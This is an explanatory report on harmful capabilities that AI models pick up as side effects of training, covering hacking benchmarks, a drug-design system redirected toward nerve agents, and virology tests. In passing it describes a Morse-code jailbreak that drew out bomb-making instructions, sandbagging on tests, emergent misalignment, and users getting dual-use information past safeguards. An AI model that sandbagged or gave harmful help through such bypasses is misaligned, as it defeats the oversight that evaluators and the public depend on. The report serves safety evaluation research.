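# Detecting harmful capabilities that AI models acquire as a side effect of training for useful ones

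## What a side capability is and how it can stay hidden

A company that trains an AI model to find and repair faults in software may end up with a model that can also break into software. Repair is the *target skill*, the ability the training was meant to produce. Breaking in is a *side capability*, which the training produced without anyone aiming for it. For example, Anthropic's announcement *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the hacking skill of a model named Claude Mythos Preview to its strength in coding and reasoning.

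Many side capabilities are harmless or welcome. Developers and governments worry about those that would help someone attack computer networks, make a chemical or biological weapon, or manipulate people. Even these are usually *dual use*, meaning that they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a security team breaking into its own employer's network to find weaknesses uses the same skills as a criminal breaking in to steal. The balance between beneficial and harmful use varies by skill. When Anthropic monitors how people use its models, it classifies detecting software flaws as dual use, because benign use is frequent, and writing attack code as "high risk dual use".

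A model can fail a test for a side capability that it has. Suppose a tester asks the software-repair model to break into a practice server, and it makes a clumsy attempt that fails. The same model might succeed with clearer instructions, a debugger and several hours. *Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, using prompts, tools, more time or compute, or further training. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between how well the model performed on a test and how well it could perform with better elicitation.

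### How training for one task teaches another

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, in stages. In *pretraining*, they run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The model tends to acquire whatever knowledge and skills help with prediction, such as grammar, chemistry or programming syntax, without anyone selecting them individually. *Fine-tuning* trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as faulty programs paired with their corrections. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries tasks and receives rewards for success, which make the behaviour that led to them more likely. Rewards for coding tasks can be automatic, based on whether the program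 passes its tests, while human raters often score answers for qualities such as politeness.

Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this does not remove the underlying knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a research review with an advisory panel from 30 countries, treats refusal training and removing harmful material from the pretraining text as separate safeguards. Only removing the material is meant to stop the ability from forming.

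All of this training changes the same parameters, so an improvement on one task can carry over to any other task that uses the same steps. For example, a buffer overflow is a flaw in which a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for some input and never checks that the input fits, so input that is too long spills into neighbouring memory. To repair the flaw, a model has to read the code, notice the missing check, work out what input would cause the spill, and add the check. An attacker needs the same steps except the last, and then shapes the spill so that the program crashes or runs the attacker's own commands.

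Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against conflating the two halves of an attack, vulnerability discovery and exploit development. Discovery overlaps most clearly with repairing software. Exploit development requires more, so skill at repair does not guarantee skill at attack. But writing an exploit is also programming, and Epoch AI notes that it is useful for defense because a working exploit helps confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

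Nobody can yet calculate in advance which side capabilities particular training will produce. Bengio and colleagues report that larger and more varied training data are known to improve overall performance, but that it is still uncertain how particular features of the data affect new capabilities.

An early, harmless example of a side capability appeared in GPT-3, a general model of text that OpenAI released in 2020. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that early investigation found GPT-3 could write simple programs from docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers attach to a piece of code. OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do that. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) attributes the ability to code in the training data that came with its own specifications.

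Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured this skill with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, each of which counts as solved only if the model's program passes a series of automatic checks. GPT-3 solved none of them. GPT-J, a smaller model from outside OpenAI whose training data were 8% code from the software-hosting site GitHub, solved about 11%. Someone who had seen only the HumanEval score would have concluded that GPT-3 could not program at all. GPT-3's score may be partly due to size, since the version tested had 12 billion parameters and the largest had 175 billion. But the test also gives no credit for a rudimentary skill, because it records only fully correct programs.

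OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 159 gigabytes of Python code and named the result Codex. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. Most of this skill evidently came from the new data rather than from ability already hidden in GPT-3. Chen and colleagues found, to their surprise, that starting from GPT-3 made training converge faster but gave no better final result than starting without a pretrained model.

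### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's *capability* is what it can do when it tries, and its *propensity* is what it tends to do. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions, many of which had nothing to do with code, up from 0% before fine-tuning. They call this emergent misalignment. Like a side capability, it is an unplanned effect of narrow training, but they measured a change in propensity rather than capability.

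*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues for studying the circumstances and incentives that lead to dangerous behaviour rather than searching for dangerous capabilities, because most people have many "dangerous capabilities" and seldom use them dangerously. This objection is reasonable for a model acting on its own. It has less force when a person means to misuse the model, because the person supplies the intention and needs only the ability from the model.

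### Three ways of staying hidden

The simplest reason a side capability goes unnoticed is that nobody tests for it. Developers measure the skill they want to improve and test for known dangers, so they can easily miss an ability that nobody considered during training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give a hypothetical case: a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that people have missed. Developers can address this problem in the first step of the work, when they choose what to look for, but not by running the existing tests more carefully.

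An ability may also stay hidden because the test for it is too weak to bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart cite CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows it was given. A later project, Naptime, put the same model in a better *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The model then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Testers deal with this problem by improving the prompts and tools and by raising the *token budget*, which is how much text the model may read and write during one attempt. If that fails, they can fine-tune a copy of the model on the task. But fine-tuning can also add an ability that the model did not have before, as Codex illustrates, so testers who find an ability this way still have to check that their training did not create it.

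In other cases the model's answers hide the ability, commonly because the model refuses. If it declines to write an exploit, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have written one. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities, mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when people asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release. It already had the knowledge, and its refusals covered only the more usual ways of asking. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a *helpful-only model*, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

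A model can also mask a capability by *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Removing refusals is not enough in that case, because a sandbagging model appears to cooperate but does badly, so evaluators need separate checks for whether it is holding back.

When a model repeatedly fails a test, the failures alone don't show whether it lacks the ability, the setup was poor, or the model held back. A capability can also stay hidden because nobody tested for it.

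### Why a failed test proves little

Successes are much easier to interpret. A model that breaks into a practice server can break into that server. Barnett and Thiergart say a completed task "conclusively establishes" the capability. This claim is slightly too strong as a general rule, because a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question or repeat a solution from its training data. The claim holds well for tasks such as writing a working exploit for a new flaw, where a lucky guess is very unlikely.

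The asymmetry arises because a model that has an ability can still fail to show it, for any of the reasons above, while a model that lacks the ability has no comparable way to appear to succeed. Most test results are therefore *lower bounds*, meaning they show that a model can do at least this much, but not how much more it could do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes this as well known in AI evaluation, and adds that a claim that a model cannot do something is "only as good as the effort spent asking".

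Some of the uncertainty comes from chance alone, and this part can be calculated. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. One of the HumanEval problems asks for a function that decodes a scrambled string, and Chen and colleagues estimated Codex's chance of solving it at 0.005 per attempt. A tester who allowed 20 attempts would see only failures about 90% of the time, and one who allowed 100 would see only failures about 61% of the time. Someone who could make a thousand attempts and check each one automatically would almost certainly get a working answer.

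Repeated failures also put an upper bound on *p*. If a model fails *n* times and never succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that *p* is below roughly 3/*n*, so 100 straight failures still allow a success rate of up to about 3%. But this bound applies only to the prompt, scaffold and token budget that were tested, and a better setup can have a quite different *p*. In the CyberSecEval case, repeating the original tests would never have shown what GPT-4 Turbo could do in the Naptime scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has found the best elicitation method.

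A model's failure on a test is still useful evidence. *Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how a developer could argue that an AI system is safe, gives GPT-2, OpenAI's far weaker predecessor to GPT-3, as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It also argues that developers who rely on a model's inability must show a large margin of safety, because later advances in scaffolding may make the model more capable. Failure on the easiest version of a task, even with generous help, is more reassuring than a narrow failure on the full version. The tester's effort also matters. Barnett and Thiergart accept that where the danger is misuse by people, a test need only bring out the capabilities that an attacker could. They doubt that current tests do even this, and testers may not know how much effort they have to match if the attacker is a state with large resources.

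The *Singapore Consensus* similarly concluded in 2025 that current tests cannot conclusively show that a model lacks a particular harmful ability. Bengio and colleagues report that in the same year Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own testing before release could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon.

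## Hacking skill from training in coding and reasoning

The hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview is the best documented case of a dangerous ability that may have arisen as a side effect of training. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and that the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Groups inside and outside the company have measured the skill, and there is little doubt that it is real. Its origin is harder to establish because Anthropic does not publish the tasks it trains its models on.

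### What Anthropic found and what it did

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes early signs during training that the model would be unusually capable in general. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before giving staff wide access, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote attacks that exploited them, with very little human guidance.

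On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced the model and said that it would not release it generally, although its formal safety policy did not require it to hold the model back. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, says the model has the skills of an advanced security researcher. Anthropic gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that includes Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had a comparable model, and offered them $100 million in usage credits.

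Some observers were suspicious of such a dramatic launch. The article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch to OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2 and says it has "elements of a publicity stunt", but grants that the caution may be justified. It also notes that Anthropic announced "thousands" of serious flaws without reporting how many it had validated.

Anthropic already had tests for hacking, so it did not have to discover this ability by accident, but the tests were too easy. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, in each of ten attempts. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software from short descriptions, it scored 83%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on a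 model's ability, so testers needed harder tasks to measure the new model, especially tasks from the last stage of an attack.

### Finding a flaw, proving it and exploiting it

An attacker first has to find a flaw, a mistake in the code that might matter for security. The next step is to write a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw, for example by making the program crash. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proof of concept shows that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it. It does not show that anyone could use the flaw to cause harm.

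A working exploit goes beyond crashing the program and gives the attacker control. The attacker usually first gains intermediate abilities, called *exploit primitives*, such as writing to a chosen part of the program's memory. The usual goal is *arbitrary code execution*, in which the target machine runs whatever commands the attacker supplies. Modern software has several layers of defence against this, including *sandboxes*, which confine a compromised part of a program so that it cannot affect the rest. Many flaws that crash a program therefore don't give an attacker control.

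Ordinary software repair gives practice in finding flaws and proving they exist, but not in exploiting them. So if hacking skill comes from training in ordinary coding, models should get better at the first two before they get better at exploitation.

### Three tests of exploitation

The first of the harder tests grew out of work on the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found a number of flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in the next version. Anthropic had the model try to exploit these flaws, and it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then turned the exercise into a standard test. The model receives crashes in 50 categories and makes five attempts starting from each, for 250 trials in total. It earns half credit for partial control of the crashing program, and full credit only if it runs its own code and copies a secret file. The setup omits the browser's process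 sandbox and some other defences, so a successful exploit would not be enough to attack an ordinary user.

Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6. A post on the Hugging Face forum, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives the jump as "2-to-181", apparently counting full exploits of these Firefox flaws. However, almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash it had started from, so the 250 trials were not 250 separate problems. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still did better. In all, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

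Surprisingly, Claude Sonnet 4.6, another Anthropic model, scored higher in the rerun, once the two best flaws were gone, so its original score had understated its ability. After reading a few transcripts, the company suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two flaws as promising and spent its effort on them without being able to finish the job. With those flaws gone, it explored others and got further.

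Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench from 41 flaws, all since repaired, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 together with the repair, so it does not have to find the flaw. Automatic checks then test for 16 abilities in five tiers, from triggering the flaw to arbitrary code execution. V8's sandbox stays on. Each model has 300 turns per attempt and makes three attempts at every flaw in each of two variants. In one variant, the model gets extra prompts to continue if it stops early.

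Cheng and colleagues report that every model could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and newer models made any progress on exploit primitives. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so in the standard setup, although one did on two flaws with a proprietary scaffold. Anthropic ran its own models for this comparison, and the benchmark's designers checked the transcripts and results.

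One of the exploits is evidence against simple memorisation. Lee had privately discussed the same plan of attack with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried it out, although Lee said no information about the technique was publicly available.

ExploitGym covers more kinds of software. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions built it, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The version that Cheng and colleagues describe has 898 repaired flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). In the main setup, the testers turn off several defences and allow two hours per flaw. The model has to capture a secret that it could reach only by running unauthorised code, and an AI judge then checks whether it used the intended flaw.

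Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of these tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. The totals rise to 226 and 36 if successes through some other flaw also count. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about 17% of the 898 tasks, but many of the tasks may be impossible. The designers told Epoch AI that they think only 60–70% of the flaws permit code execution. If so, Mythos Preview succeeded on 25–29% of the achievable tasks.

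Cheng and colleagues also tested models on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They used 12 contracts whose weaknesses became public after 1 January 2026, when every model's training data had already ended, so the models are unlikely to have seen the solutions. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 within eight attempts each. It took about $35 million in simulated funds, against roughly $20 million for the next best model. The sample is small, though, and a few valuable contracts can dominate the total.

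### Outside tests and the wider trend

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solves 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. No model had solved any challenge at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on "The Last Ones", a *cyber range*, which is a simulated computer network where a model has to carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

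The range had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks that it already has access to.

Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office-network part and never properly attempted the rest. The warning was sensible, since AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. The original failure therefore applies to the earlier version but not to the later one with the same name.

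AISI also tracks a model's *time horizon*, the time a human expert needs for the longest tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, which is nearly a threefold increase per year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase per year.

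Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then rose well above even the faster trend. It is hard to tell how far above, because AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth after AISI lifted its cap on tokens. These results therefore can't show how long a task would have to be before either model began to fail. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

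Epoch AI reached a similar view by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single score. Epoch estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Epoch AI found weaker evidence of a leap in *finding* flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Even some small models can reportedly recognise several of them when shown the relevant code. In curl, a widely used code library that had already been heavily checked, including by other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one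 minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

This makes the case more puzzling. The clearest jump was in exploitation, the stage that has the least in common with ordinary repair work.

### Side effect or direct training?

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, but Anthropic said only that it had not *explicitly* trained the model's hacking capabilities. A developer could truthfully say this even after rewarding a model for reproducing crashes and repairing memory errors, which is practice for much of what an attacker does. The training data also included public text from the internet, where security researchers publish detailed accounts of their exploits.

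The rival explanation is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Mythos Preview directly on attacking software. This is an inference from the results, not inside knowledge, but the argument for it is good. Hacking suits reinforcement learning very well because there is a vast supply of open-source software to practise on and a program can check whether an attack worked. Anthropic already had the systems for training models on long coding tasks, and it could have adapted the hacking exercises from its safety tests. A sharp rise in one skill is also more typical of targeted training than of a larger model or more training text, which tend to raise many skills moderately.

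If hacking skill is a side effect, it should grow along with general coding ability and appear even in models whose developer avoided hacking tasks. If it came from direct training, it should outpace a model's other abilities, and equally capable models without that training should be clearly worse at it. A developer can avoid hacking skill that comes from deliberate exercises by leaving them out, but if the skill is a side effect of coding practice, any sufficiently good coding model will have it.

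Mythos Preview's other results give some support to the side-effect account, because the jump in hacking coincided with an unusually large general improvement. On GraphWalks, a test of tracing connections through very long documents, the model scored 80%, against 38.7% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also combined results from hundreds of benchmarks into one index and found that its models' rate of improvement had risen by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it split the timeline. It attributes the rise to particular advances by its human researchers, which it has not described publicly. The evidence is not decisive, since Anthropic could also have trained directly on long-document tasks.

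GPT-5.5's similar jump in hacking skill would be good evidence of a side effect if OpenAI had not trained the model on hacking, but the test results do not show whether it did. Any large developer can build hacking exercises, so direct training could explain jumps at two companies just as easily. The result does make it unlikely that the skill depends on a discovery unique to Anthropic.

The comparison with software engineering is a little better. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, close to the 4.7 months that AISI found for hacking. One would expect similar rates if both skills had a common source. But including Mythos Preview shortens the software doubling time only slightly, to 4 months, while in hacking the model rose far above the trend. This might point to something extra in its hacking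 skill, or it might mean little, because adding one model barely changes a doubling time fitted to many.

Later models from Anthropic provide the most useful evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that any hacking skill in Claude Sonnet 5 "likely emerges from its general capabilities". *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that Anthropic "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5, released in July, on cyber tasks, as it had with the preceding Opus 4.8. Opus 5 still improved greatly at these tasks.

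The improvement shows up in several tests. One of those in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is OSS-Fuzz, an internal test that takes its targets from the Google project of the same name. The model gets a fully patched open-source program and no clues, and must find a flaw and exploit it as far as it can. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports results on the same tests. The table compares four models. Mythos 5 is the June 2026 successor to Mythos Preview.

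| Model | OSS-Fuzz: targets with a flaw found | OSS-Fuzz: targets with a complete exploit | Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 trials | ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 | 99 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 221 | 132 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 245 | 222 |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the number of full exploits rose sixfold on the Firefox flaws and from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench, although apparently neither model was deliberately given hacking practice. AISI tested early versions of Opus 5, which performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview and completed "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts. If Anthropic's description of the training is accurate, general training is enough to produce roughly the level of hacking skill that led the company to withhold Mythos Preview three and a half months earlier.

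Other factors may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on text generated by other models, so it could have picked up skill from a model with more hacking practice. Its training data also run to May 2026, after Mozilla had repaired the Firefox flaws, and may include public discussion of them. ITPro reports that Anthropic had tried to reduce the hacking performance of Opus 4.7, the model before Opus 4.8. If some of that effect carried over to Opus 4.8, part of the later rise could be a recovery. None of these factors seems likely to account for the whole improvement, but nobody outside Anthropic can check.

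The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 better fits the explanation that hacking skill comes from direct training. Anthropic rates the two as comparable on many general tests, with Opus 5 sometimes ahead. They are also about equally good at finding flaws, although the OSS-Fuzz test may have a practical ceiling near 80%, since three models scored within 1.3 percentage points of each other. Yet Mythos 5 produced three times as many complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz and 90 more on Firefox. Anthropic may have given the Mythos models training in exploitation that it withheld from Opus 5. Alternatively, the Mythos models may have some general strength, such as persistence on very hard problems, that matters more for exploits than for most benchmarks.

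Anthropic's documents for the later Mythos models do not settle the question. In its introductions to the hacking results for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, Anthropic says the skill probably came from general ability, but it says nothing similar for Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1. This omission does not show that Anthropic trained those two models on hacking tasks, and even proof that it had would not reveal much about Mythos Preview. Still, if Anthropic had kept hacking tasks out of the training of its strongest models, it would have had an obvious reason to mention it.

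There is therefore good evidence that training in coding and reasoning also produces hacking skill. The evidence is strongest for finding flaws, but the effect extends partly to exploiting them. It is still uncertain how much of Mythos Preview's leap this effect explains. In its announcement of Opus 5, Anthropic attributed the model's progress on cyber tasks to general improvement without qualification, but in the system card it called this only the *likely* source. Settling the question would require a list of the training tasks, or an experiment that trains otherwise identical models with and without the suspected material.

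## The cases in chemistry, biology and persuasion

The dispute over Mythos Preview is about how Anthropic trained it. Nobody doubts that the finished model could hack without further changes. In the best-known chemistry demonstration, however, researchers had to alter a system before it produced anything dangerous. Each case therefore raises the questions of whether the ability was unplanned and whether the model had it before anyone adapted it. Adapting a model here means retraining it or changing the goal it works towards. Prompting does not count, because it leaves the model unchanged.

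### A drug-design system turned towards poisons

The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on scientific developments that might affect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. It invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to talk about possible misuses of AI in its field, and the company decided to try one. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described the result in a 2022 commentary. They write that before the invitation, the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us". Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, reproduce the commentary's first page.

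The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them with models that predict how they will behave in the body. Normally, a molecule gains points for predicted activity against a disease and loses points for predicted toxicity. To apply that penalty, the system must have learned to estimate toxicity. This is the side capability, since the estimates are just as useful to someone looking for poisons.

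Urbina and colleagues rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it, and steered the search towards compounds like the nerve agent VX. In under six hours, the system produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the system predicted to be more toxic than the known ones.

The rediscovered nerve agents are the best evidence that the system had learned something real, because the researchers say its training data did not include them. The new molecules are weaker evidence, because nobody synthesised or tested them and their toxicity is only a prediction. Some of these predictions are probably too high, since a search that keeps the highest-scoring molecules tends to keep those whose toxicity the scoring model overestimates. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, concludes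 that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect such software, but not that the molecules it produced are toxic.

According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the results made Urbina and Ekins uncomfortable, and they decided not even to narrow down the list by computer. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, said past weapons programmes had shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Elana Fertig, of Johns Hopkins University, thought generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up developing a weapon.

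The ability was only partly unplanned. The company had deliberately built toxicity prediction into its system to avoid harm, but had not foreseen that it could be used to seek out toxic molecules instead. Part of the ability was also missing until the researchers modified the system. The unmodified version steered away from toxic molecules, so a tester who ran it in the normal way would have found nothing alarming. The researchers had to change its objective, and they also added public data and a scoring model suited to the new goal. They did not publish the details.

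These changes were small, though. Scientific American reports that they took a bit of programming, open-source data and a 2015 Mac. Urbina said the work was no different from what the company had done before. The company had already used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as VX, because such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that drug-design software is dual use, but weaker evidence that a model can acquire a complete dangerous skill by accident.

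### Chat models and practical virology

In biology, general chat models did well on tests of dangerous knowledge without anyone adapting them. The best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about practical work in a virus laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed. Many of the questions include images. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, chose methods with dual-use potential but left out openly hazardous material.

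*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which each question has 4 to 10 statements and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. Tossing a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement question right about 0.1% of the time. Human experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues, averaged about 22%.

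By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026). In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52% and beat every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. Anthropic reports 57.4% for Mythos Preview and 48.3% for Opus 4.6, but these figures are not directly comparable with SecureBio's because Anthropic gave its models search tools and reported the best score among several versions of each.

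SecureBio has since built related tests, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has similar questions about the pathogens that experts consider most open to misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on it, again above every expert. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 did better on the questions they answered, but Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the test and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. If SecureBio had counted refusals as wrong answers, Opus 4 would have scored below 10%, and a reader might have concluded that it knew little virology. Scoring only the answered questions could instead overstate a model's knowledge, because the model may refuse the hardest or most specialised ones.

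Other new tests give the model tasks to carry out. *ABC-Bench* (2026) argues that tests should treat models as agents with tools and cover several steps on the way to causing harm. Its tasks include designing DNA fragments and writing code for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 beat the median human expert on them, although it partly or completely refused 23% of attempts at one task. SecureBio found that even when the model refused, it usually still submitted a partly correct answer. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, models do best on well-documented tasks that are mainly coding, but are closer to the human level on tasks that need biological creativity.

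That pattern suggests that some biological skill comes from general skill at programming. Another test in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview also suggests this. The company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished measurements of RNA sequences, and the model had to use them to predict how other sequences would function and then design better ones. The task is mostly data analysis and building predictive models. On average, Mythos Preview did better than three-quarters of the 57 specialists who had attempted it, but not as well as the best ones.

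Models probably get their *knowledge* of virology from the general text in their pretraining, not from coding practice. Meta's Code World Model is a model for programming, and its developers were presumably not trying to teach it about viruses. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) puts it roughly level with human experts on both the Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and at or below other open-source models. If coding practice were the source, a coding model should have scored higher than the others. A more direct check would be to remove the text about virology and train again, much as some developers of genome models have left out viral sequences.

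The ability is harder to call unplanned in the leading chat models, because their developers want them to be good at science. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks, as part of an effort to speed up biological research. Troubleshooting an experiment with a harmless virus is close to what OpenAI now wants its models to do, and much of the same advice would apply to a dangerous one. Skill with dangerous viruses may still be a side capability, but it is very similar to the target skill.

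### From test scores to help in a laboratory

A high score on a virology test does not show that a model can help someone make a virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that its results on the Virology Capabilities Test measure knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Researchers test for this more directly with *uplift trials*, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model.

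Anthropic ran two such trials with Mythos Preview, in which participants produced written plans and did no laboratory work. In one, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders scored the protocols out of 96 points and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

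The 12 participants who used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as notable. No protocol was complete, and the best had two critical failures. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. However, the model averaged 4.0 failures in five runs where it worked alone with tools, so the biologists added little to what it could do by itself.

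The groups were small, and the differences between them may partly reflect the conditions. In an earlier trial, ten people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, but they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. If such details or chance can make a newer model look worse by one failure, Mythos Preview's lead of 1.3 failures over Opus 4.5 is not strong evidence of a large improvement.

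In the other trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts did not judge any of the plans to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they considered the results similar to those with earlier models. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists question the model directly. Their median rating of its help was 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Several found it most useful in the fields they knew least about, but one warned that people are also worst at spotting errors in those fields.

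Novices have more to gain from a model than PhD-level biologists do. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology eight sets of tasks that required only a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

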